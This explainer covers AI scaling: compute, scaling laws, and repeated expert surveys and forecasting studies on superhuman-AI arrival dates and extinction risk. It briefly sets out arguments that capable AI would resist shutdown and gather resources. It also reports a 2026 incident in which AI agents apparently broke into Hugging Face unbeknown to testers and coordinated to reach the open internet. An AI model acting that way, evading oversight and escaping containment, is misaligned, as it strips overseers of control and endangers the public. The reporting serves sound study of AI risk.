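# Scaling compute and data: whether it changed expert views on the danger of superhuman AI, and whether it is enough for general intelligence

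## What scaling means and how it could bear on danger

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means making systems more capable by using bigger models, more training data and more computing power. Since about 2020 it has been the main way to improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about whether scaling, without new scientific ideas, can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They also disagree about whether the progress from scaling so far is a reason to worry more about superhuman AI, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

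### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short word or part of one; according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), three English words make about four tokens. A training algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

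A common rule of thumb for training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where *C* is compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two for making the prediction and four for working out the corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 3.14 × 10²³.

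GPT-3 is the middle member of the sequence that people usually have in mind when they talk about scaling.

| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 4 to 28 billion (estimates) | about 2.5 × 10²⁰, at 28 billion tokens |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | about 13 trillion (estimate) | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |

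Only the GPT-3 row of the table is reliable throughout. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, gives the size of the training text as 40 gigabytes. The Our World in Data article puts this at 4 billion tokens, while *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks where larger models do worse, puts it at 28 billion. The compute figure for GPT-4 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI inputs, which estimated it from the likely hardware and training time and marks it as low-precision. By the table's figures, compute grew about 80,000-fold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, though a separate Epoch AI analysis implies a ratio nearer 10,000.

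The models' abilities also improved. GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs and showed what OpenAI called "rudimentary reading comprehension". GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues reported that its score on a set of trivia questions rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with several, but that it still struggled with some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 placed around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 placed in the bottom 10%.

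### Sutton's lesson and Branwen's hypothesis

The idea behind this is older than GPT-3. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding successful attempts at tasks), stated it in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that seventy years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

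Sutton offered four cases. Chess researchers spent years encoding what strong players know, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by deep search through possible moves. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with search plus learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems full of hand-coded knowledge about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own features displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton attributes this mostly to the price of computation, which falls exponentially while researchers tend to plan as if the supply were fixed. Building in human knowledge therefore helps within a project but loses over a longer period to search or learning that uses vastly more computation.

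Sutton selected four famous successes and did not count the cases where extra computation helped little. His lesson is also narrower than many of its admirers suppose. He warned against building knowledge into systems by hand, which leaves plenty of room for new ideas about learning. Researchers had to invent self-play and convolutional networks (the standard design for vision) before anyone could scale them.

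Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay prompted by GPT-3. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at very large scale. Branwen argues that learning to predict text might produce intelligence because of what a model must learn to reduce its errors, which he measures in bits per character (fewer is better). Random guessing scores 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies brings that to about 5, learning vocabulary to 3 or 4, and at about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. People score roughly 0.7. The remaining gains are tiny and hard to achieve. For example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" in a sentence about ice cream saves less than 0.02 bits per character. To close the gap with people, a model would therefore have to learn difficult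 things, such as keeping track of who is dead, knowing that a freezer freezes, and following a scheme among a dozen characters.

Branwen admitted that he had never found this convincing on its own, because the necessary text might not exist or the models might level off first. He found GPT-3 more persuasive because it was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and the improvement had kept to its earlier trend. Researchers express this kind of regularity in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. Branwen also conceded that, as far as he knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively which abilities would appear at which size.

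He distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. On the strong one, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. On the weak one, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, researchers must still invent several components, each of which can then grow. (That was an outsider's reading of DeepMind in 2020, and the laboratory might have put it differently.)

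### Three claims, and two meanings of "alone"

Arguments about scaling often conflate three claims: that past progress came mainly from compute and data, that more of both will lead to general intelligence, and that this makes superhuman AI more dangerous. Someone can believe one and reject the next.

Many people accept the claim about the past. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", and the Our World in Data article credits larger systems more than scientific breakthroughs. Someone can accept this without believing that scaling will lead to AGI. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a sceptic expects people to make wonderful things with bigger models but denies that those models will be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 is not. Someone else might think scaling will produce AGI and expect it to go well. A person can also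 fear superhuman AI while believing that language models won't lead to it, because another approach may work later.

The claim that "scaling alone is enough" is also ambiguous, because "scaling" has a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, it means training the same kind of model by the same method with more parameters, data and compute. In the broad sense, it means using more compute by any general method, including reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Test-time compute is the computation a model does on a problem after training, for instance by reasoning at length before it answers.

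The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is close to strict scaling. Brown and colleagues described their approach as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of model, data and training. Participants in an expert workshop found it remarkable that the new abilities had come merely from size and data (*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, 2021).

With GPT-4, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from scaling alone, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, compute and training method. OpenAI also added training on human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers steer further training. That stage does not explain the exam results, since the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after it. An undisclosed improvement in the main training method could still explain them.

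By late 2024, headlines were declaring scaling dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies were reportedly getting too little from extra compute in pretraining, the initial next-token stage. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it appeared in February 2025. This is evidence about scaling in the strict sense. Developers were still scaling in the broader sense by putting more compute into reasoning at the time of use, as OpenAI did with its o1 model, and total spending did not slow. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

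Algorithmic progress (better methods that reach a given performance with less compute) complicates both camps' positions. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his 2022 follow-up, Branwen credited the field's advance "almost entirely" to hardware and "making better use of hardware". A sceptic could reasonably reply that making better use of hardware takes new ideas. The two might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether scaling was enough.

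If the broad sense of the scaling hypothesis covers any general method, including those nobody has invented yet, then no result could refute it. The hypothesis is definite only as the claim that scaling *known* general methods is enough to produce general intelligence. Even then, a sceptic who means the strict sense and an enthusiast who means the broad one can both be right.

### Splitting the risk in two

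The case for danger predates the scaling of language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about it in the 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, five years before GPT-2. They argued that a very capable system could have almost any final goal, and that for most goals it helps to stay switched on, gather resources and prevent interference. They also argued that it is hard to specify a goal that is safe to pursue with superhuman ability, and that the first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it. This argument does not depend on language models or large data centres, and Bostrom also considered other routes to superintelligence, such as emulating a human brain. Scaling could therefore succeed or fail without affecting the core of the argument.

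Where scaling does bear on danger becomes clearer if one splits a risk estimate into two factors:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{arrival by date } T) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{arrival by } T)$$

Catastrophe here means an extinction-level outcome that superhuman AI causes: human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher in 2019 gives superhuman AI a 30% chance of arriving within some fixed period, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Her overall estimate of the risk is 3%. After GPT-4, she raises the chance of arrival to 60% and changes nothing else. Her overall estimate doubles to 6%, although she thinks superhuman AI is exactly as dangerous as before. If she also concludes that faster arrival leaves less time to prepare, and raises the chance of catastrophe if it arrives to 15%, her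 overall estimate becomes 9%.

The result is different when the question has no end date. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a colleague is 80% sure superhuman AI will arrive eventually, with the same 10% conditional risk, for a total of 8%. If GPT-4 leads him to move his best guess for the arrival date from 2070 to 2040, the total is still 8%, because both dates count as "eventually". It changes only if scaling makes him more confident that superhuman AI will come at all, or if he thinks an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one. His answer to an open-ended question about risk can therefore stay the same even if he has drastically changed his mind about the next twenty years.

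### Routes to more danger, and to less

Scaling can affect both factors. If a known method needs only money and chips to produce superhuman AI, it may come sooner, because it no longer depends on a discovery that might take decades. An earlier arrival also leaves less time for safety research and government action, which raises the conditional risk if people would have used the extra years well.

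There is also the matter of how these systems come to have their abilities. Nobody programmed GPT-3 to learn tasks from examples. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average error accurately from far smaller training runs, yet reported that some capabilities stayed hard to predict. On one test, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Here the surprise was pleasant. The Our World in Data article gives the worry in general form: if harmful behaviour can appear abruptly with size, developers will find it harder to anticipate and control. (It also notes a dissenting view, that some of the abruptness comes from the way tests score partial success.)

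However, a language model learns from an immense record of what people value, forbid and mean by their requests, much of which earlier theorists expected designers to have to spell out. Absorbing these human norms might make a system easier to direct, but the evidence is suggestive at most. OpenAI reported that human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts in a test of following what users wanted, but those were ordinary requests. Branwen drew a darker conclusion from the same training data: text is full of people pursuing goals, including villains, so a model that predicts text well learns to act as an agent when prompted to. An older objection is that a superhuman system would presumably know what people want, so the danger depends on whether that knowledge governs its actions. Reinforcement learning makes this objection more pressing, because rewards for success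 then shape the system's behaviour alongside human writing.

The other reason for reassurance is that compute is physical. Epoch AI calculated that a training run on the current trend would draw about 6 gigawatts by 2030. At the time of the calculation, all the data centres in the United States together drew around 20. An installation of that size is hard to hide, so governments can regulate it, whereas they could not regulate a breakthrough that ran on a desktop computer in the same way. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models above it.

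A threshold on training compute is less precise than it looks, though. Epoch AI could not determine whether another 22 models exceeded it. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch has to estimate compute from test scores, with an average error of about a factor of two. It does not make these estimates for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also reflect compute at the time of use. A training-compute threshold fits strict scaling best. It does not count the compute used to run a model, and algorithmic progress steadily lowers the compute needed for a given level of ability.

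## Repeated surveys of researchers on danger and arrival dates

The broadest evidence on whether scaling changed researchers' minds comes from surveys in which researchers answered the same questions before and after GPT-3 and GPT-4. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. From the first round to the last, the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of human-level AI moved nineteen years earlier. Their estimates of the danger also rose, but by much less and in different years.

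### Four rounds of near-identical questions

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues to take its surveys, whatever their specialism. In 2016 and 2022 it drew them from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports 738 responses from about 4,271 researchers contacted, a response rate of 17%. In October 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses to that round, a rate of 15%.

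The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%), and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

The main question about dates concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human matters in itself, such as jury service, to consider what is feasible rather than what companies adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half estimate the probability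 of HLMI by three given dates.

AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI arriving by year *t*, and the headline date is the year in which the average of these probabilities reaches 50%. The average combines people who expect HLMI within a decade with people who put it centuries away, so the headline date is neither the typical researcher's prediction nor the date by which half of researchers expect HLMI.

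The surveys include two kinds of question about danger. In the first, used since 2016, respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second, which AI Impacts added in 2022, asks more directly how probable it is that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents, chosen at random, get a variant of this question instead. One variant attributes the catastrophe to people's inability to control advanced AI, and another, added in 2023, limits it to the next hundred years. The risk figures in the table are answers to the direct question without these additions.

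| Round | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date | Extinction-level outcome, median | Extinction-level outcome, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | later than 2116 | not asked | not asked |
| June to August 2022 | 2060 (first published as 2059) | 2164 | 5% | 15.7% |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 18.3% |

Full automation of labour means that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The dates respondents gave for this and for HLMI were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024, although they ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Before the automation question, respondents consider when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, and thinking about specific jobs may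 make full automation seem further off. Some may also picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks.

Answers also depend on whether the survey gives people probabilities and asks for dates, or gives them dates and asks for probabilities. In 2023, people who were given probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who were given dates put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the change between any two successive rounds, so none of these dates is very reliable as a forecast. The changes from round to round are more reliable, because AI Impacts kept the wording and the mix of framings almost constant.

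### The dates jumped after ChatGPT, not after GPT-3

GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first scaling laws for language models all appeared between 2016 and 2022. If researchers had responded promptly to this evidence for scaling, their forecasts should have changed over that period, but the 50% date for HLMI moved by one year. (AI Impacts described its original figure as a timeline about eight years shorter, from 45 years away to 37, but six of those years had passed between the surveys.) GPT-3 persuaded Branwen in 2020, but two years later the average forecast of people publishing at the main machine-learning conferences had barely changed.

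The date then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's first Claude models all came out in between. Researchers may have responded late to scaling, because many needed to use the resulting models before they took scaling laws seriously. Or they may have responded to the publicity. During the same months, many people signed two open letters about AI safety, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to discuss regulation. ChatGPT was also a bigger jump in accessibility than in scale, since OpenAI built it on a model descended from GPT-3 and made it free to use.

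Opinion also changed less than the thirteen-year shift in the 50% date suggests. In 2022 the average curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, and a straight line between those points gives about 33% for 2047. The 2023 respondents gave 50% for that year, so the estimated chance of arrival by 2047 rose by roughly 17 percentage points. That is a substantial shift, but it moved the 50% date by more than a decade only because the curve is so shallow. The date at which the curve reaches 10% moved only from 2029 to 2027.

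Thirty-two questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, were the same in 2022 and 2023. Between the two surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Respondents who thought that GPT-4 had revealed a general law of progress might have been expected to move nearly all the dates earlier. There was less room for that here, because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, but it is still odd that a third of the dates moved later in the year GPT-4 was released.

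The December 2024 round coincided with the headlines about the end of scaling, but the HLMI date still moved another five years earlier, and the automation date another eighteen. These shifts are consistent with researchers responding to scaling in the broad sense, or to AI progress of any kind, but not with researchers tying their forecasts to pretraining alone and losing confidence when its returns seemed to fall.

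### Estimates of the danger moved less

While the predicted arrival dates shifted sharply, the median answer to the direct question about extinction-level outcomes stayed at 5% and the mean hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the arrival of GPT-4 did not change how dangerous researchers thought AI was, because only 149 people answered this version of the question in 2022. Their answers varied so widely that the mean could easily be three points off in either direction, enough to hide a modest rise.

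The older question gives a better test, with 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. Respondents also have to assume that HLMI will exist, so their answers measure only the risk if it arrives. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the proportion of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. On this measure, researchers became slightly less worried in the year GPT-4 was released. Part of the fall may reflect a lower expectation of extreme outcomes in general, since Grace and colleagues found that the average combined probability of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes fell slightly.

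The median on the direct question then doubled to 10% in December 2024, but this exaggerates the change in opinion. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half of the respondents give 10% or more. Near that point, the median can double if a few respondents in every hundred move from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the variant. Portfolio reports that 51% did so across the three variants in 2024.

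The combined mean for the three variants rose more modestly, from 16.6% in 2023 (2,637 answers) to 18.2% in 2024 (1,489 answers). If the answers were as spread out in 2024 as in 2023, and AI Impacts divided respondents among the variants in the same proportions, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.8 points between samples of these sizes. The actual difference is about twice that, so worry probably increased slightly.

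The high means come from a minority of very worried people. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance of an extinction-level outcome, while a quarter of those who answered the older question in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes. A change of a point or two in the average is weak evidence about any of these groups.

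The order of events fits poorly with the idea that scaling raised worry by bringing superhuman AI closer. Expected arrival dates changed most when risk estimates showed no clear change, and risk estimates rose when dates moved only five years. Researchers may have first accepted that HLMI could come in their lifetimes and only later thought through the consequences. The direct question also has no end date, so answers to it would not change if researchers merely expected the same danger sooner. The hundred-year variant would be somewhat more sensitive to dates, but AI Impacts did not ask it before 2023.

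Several other answers in the series bear on whether researchers came to see advanced AI itself as more dangerous:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society should give AI safety research more, or much more, priority | 49% | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Median chance that AI is vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% | – |
| The same, within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% | – |

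Support for safety research rose by twenty points while the forecast date for HLMI stayed the same, and it has barely changed since. Scaling may have contributed to that rise, since GPT-3 appeared in those years. But AI Impacts' definition of safety research includes interpretability and policy work as well as long-term risks, so researchers in 2022 could have wanted more of it because biased or unreliable systems bothered them. Much of the worry about extinction concerns the step from human-level to superhuman AI. The typical researcher surveyed after GPT-4 was released thought a quick step about as likely as the typical researcher surveyed before GPT-2 did.

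AI Impacts also shows respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong objective may sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. In 2022, 58% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, compared with 54% in 2023. In both years, 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. These results provide little evidence that GPT-4 persuaded the field of the danger.

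In the latest round, the proportion of researchers who would feel most optimistic if AI progress were *much* slower over the next five years rose from 5% to 9%, which is one sign of greater caution. However, about 34% wanted at least somewhat slower progress in both years, and in 2024 as many wanted faster progress.

### Different people each time

The surveys cover the field at four points in time but do not follow individuals, so the average answer can shift without anyone changing their mind. This matters more than usual because the field is growing fast. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had entered it since 2018. Many of the 2023 respondents were not researchers when AI Impacts ran its first survey, and someone who chose the field because of large language models may well expect more from them than an older colleague does.

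The change from two venues to six is probably a smaller problem, though a more obvious one. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions where they checked. Other differences in who takes part could still matter. For example, people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else and were less likely than average to respond.

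The surveys may also miss the most relevant people. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws its list. These researchers see the results of the largest training runs first and may be more or less worried than academics, but the series is least able to measure their reaction to scaling.

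*Forecasting AI Progress*, published in 2022 by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a late-2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016. It is the closest thing to a panel, in which the same people answer repeatedly. Among the repeat respondents, the 50% date for HLMI moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Because the survey took place after GPT-2 came out but before GPT-3, it is weak evidence that the first stage of scaling did not bring forecasts forward, and no evidence about the later stages.

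AI Impacts cautions against comparing Zhang's wider results with its own, because Zhang's team reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI. Zhang's respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys before and after, and it is unknown how much of the difference is due to wording. In 2022, AI Impacts also recontacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey, to compare the same people's answers over time. That period includes the release of GPT-3, but AI Impacts left the results of this comparison out of the summary it published that August.

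None of the four survey rounds included a question about why respondents' views had changed. Without one, even a perfect panel could not show whether scaling changed researchers' views on danger. A researcher whose estimate rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024 might have been influenced by scaling, a colleague's argument, competition between companies or the news.

### Whether the surveys attract the worried

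Critics often object that people who already fear AI are more likely to answer these surveys. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best argument compares groups within the sample. People who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear, yet their median probability of an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

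This answers the complaint well for the 2023 median, but less well for the mean, which depends on the minority who give very high numbers. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

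A much smaller survey shows how much selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event on the subject answered a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median for AI researchers. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but most of the gap almost certainly comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

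The other complaint, made in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that asking for a probability of extinction already steers people towards extreme scenarios. Some experimental evidence supports a related worry, that estimates depend on how the question is asked. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way.

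Grace replies that she knows of only one instance of the effect, and that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have presumably had more chance to notice such a mistake, give similar or slightly higher numbers. These replies are reasonable evidence that respondents probably meant 5%, but they don't show that 5% is correct. A fixed bias in the question would distort every round about equally, so it would affect the level of the estimates more than their change over time.

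Portfolio mentions a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named existential risk, though the survey had a response rate of 4%. This result is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

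Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a different explanation of which experts worry. Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources help with most goals. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. If familiarity produces concern, worry could have grown after 2022 because the arguments became well known, whatever researchers thought about scaling.

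Familiarity may result from concern as well as cause it, since people read about what already troubles them. AI Impacts' data suggest that the link is weaker than Field's results imply, because the median was the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject. The effect of familiarity is also hard to separate from that of scaling. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the old arguments newsworthy, so a researcher who first read them in 2023 may have been responding indirectly to scaling.

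### Forecasters who argued about it for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out what would change people's minds. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament on threats to humanity for subject experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Weeks of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

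The follow-up took place in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, and the typical sceptic put in 80 hours. The median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

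The study defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so its figures are not directly comparable with AI Impacts'. The institute also deliberately chose an unrepresentative concerned group, which it recruited through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. But the study was meant to find out why people disagree, and including people who disagree strongly helps with that.

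The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The two groups therefore disagreed almost entirely about what would happen afterwards. They differed on how long AI would then take to become far better than people at everything relevant, whether it would develop goals that led to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future, and the sceptics gave 2450.

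If sceptics already think that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work, further evidence of this from scaling gives them little reason to worry more. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this more directly by asking participants which events before 2030 would change their estimates. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were expected to change them little. One of the questions expected to change them most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would on average shrink a typical gap between a concerned participant and a sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

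Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates of the danger during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4's release. Three people are too few to generalize from, but their answers show how a success of scaling can lower someone's estimate of the danger, rather than raise it, if it alarms policymakers and the public in time.

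The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it, and that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to the Greek site Insider.gr, which cites a Bloomberg article. This incident is much closer to what the sceptics asked for than a higher exam score, but it would not settle the question that the participants considered in 2023, because it is not the same as a system copying itself and resisting shutdown.

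The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects predictions from experts, superforecasters and the public that are specific enough to check later. Checking them can show whose forecasts deserve attention, which the AI Impacts series does not do in the same way. The results so far show wide disagreement about capabilities as well as danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century". A quarter of experts gave AI a chance of about 30% or less of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it about 81% or more.

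In late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Drawing on the institute's surveys, Bloomberg wrote that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but called the odds worryingly high. The institute's forecasts predate the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in by a month or more, and AI Impacts' most recent answers predate it by a year and a half.

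## Experts who explained why they changed their minds

AI Impacts never asked its respondents why their answers had changed, but several well-known researchers have publicly explained their own changes of mind. Their accounts can show that a line of reasoning persuaded somebody, but not how common that is. In the last column of the table, "models" means the person reacted to what particular systems could do, and "scaling" means the person reacted to the trend linking size to performance.

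| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Cause the person names | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Before 2023: AI smarter than people is 30 to 50 years away or more | May 2023: 5 to 20 years away, and a threat to human survival | Chatbots' reasoning; digital copies can pool what they learn | Models, theoretical point |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2022: would probably not have signed a call for a pause | 2023: signs one; human-level AI possible within two decades | An "unexpected acceleration" | Models |
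| Douglas Hofstadter | 2022: GPT-3 understands nothing | 2023: the technology is "terrifying" | Systems he expected to fail kept succeeding | Models |
| Dario Amodei and other Anthropic founders | 2016: AI safety deserves research | 2023: enormous effects possible within a decade | Larger models improve predictably | Scaling |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020: transformative AI around 2050 | 2022: around 2040 | Scaling kept working; a lower bar for "transformative" | Scaling, theoretical points |
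| Yann LeCun | Fear of an AI takeover is baseless | Unchanged | – | – |
| Gary Marcus | 2022: scaling will not fix unreliable systems | 2023: signs the pause letter, still doubts scaling | Unreliable AI in wide use | Models |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2000s: superhuman AI is likely to be fatal | The same, with less hope | Theory that predates language models | Theoretical point |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2018: AGI around 2070 | January 2026: end of 2030. November 2026: automated AI research probably in 2027 | Test results, then faster AI research | Mixed |
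| Paul Christiano | 2023: 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 | November 2026: about one in three within a year | Results in mathematics and computer science; faster AI research | Models, AI speeding up AI research |
| Jacob Coxon | Not recorded | September 2026: control could be lost by the end of 2027 | A race towards self-improving AI | AI speeding up AI research |

### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter in 2023

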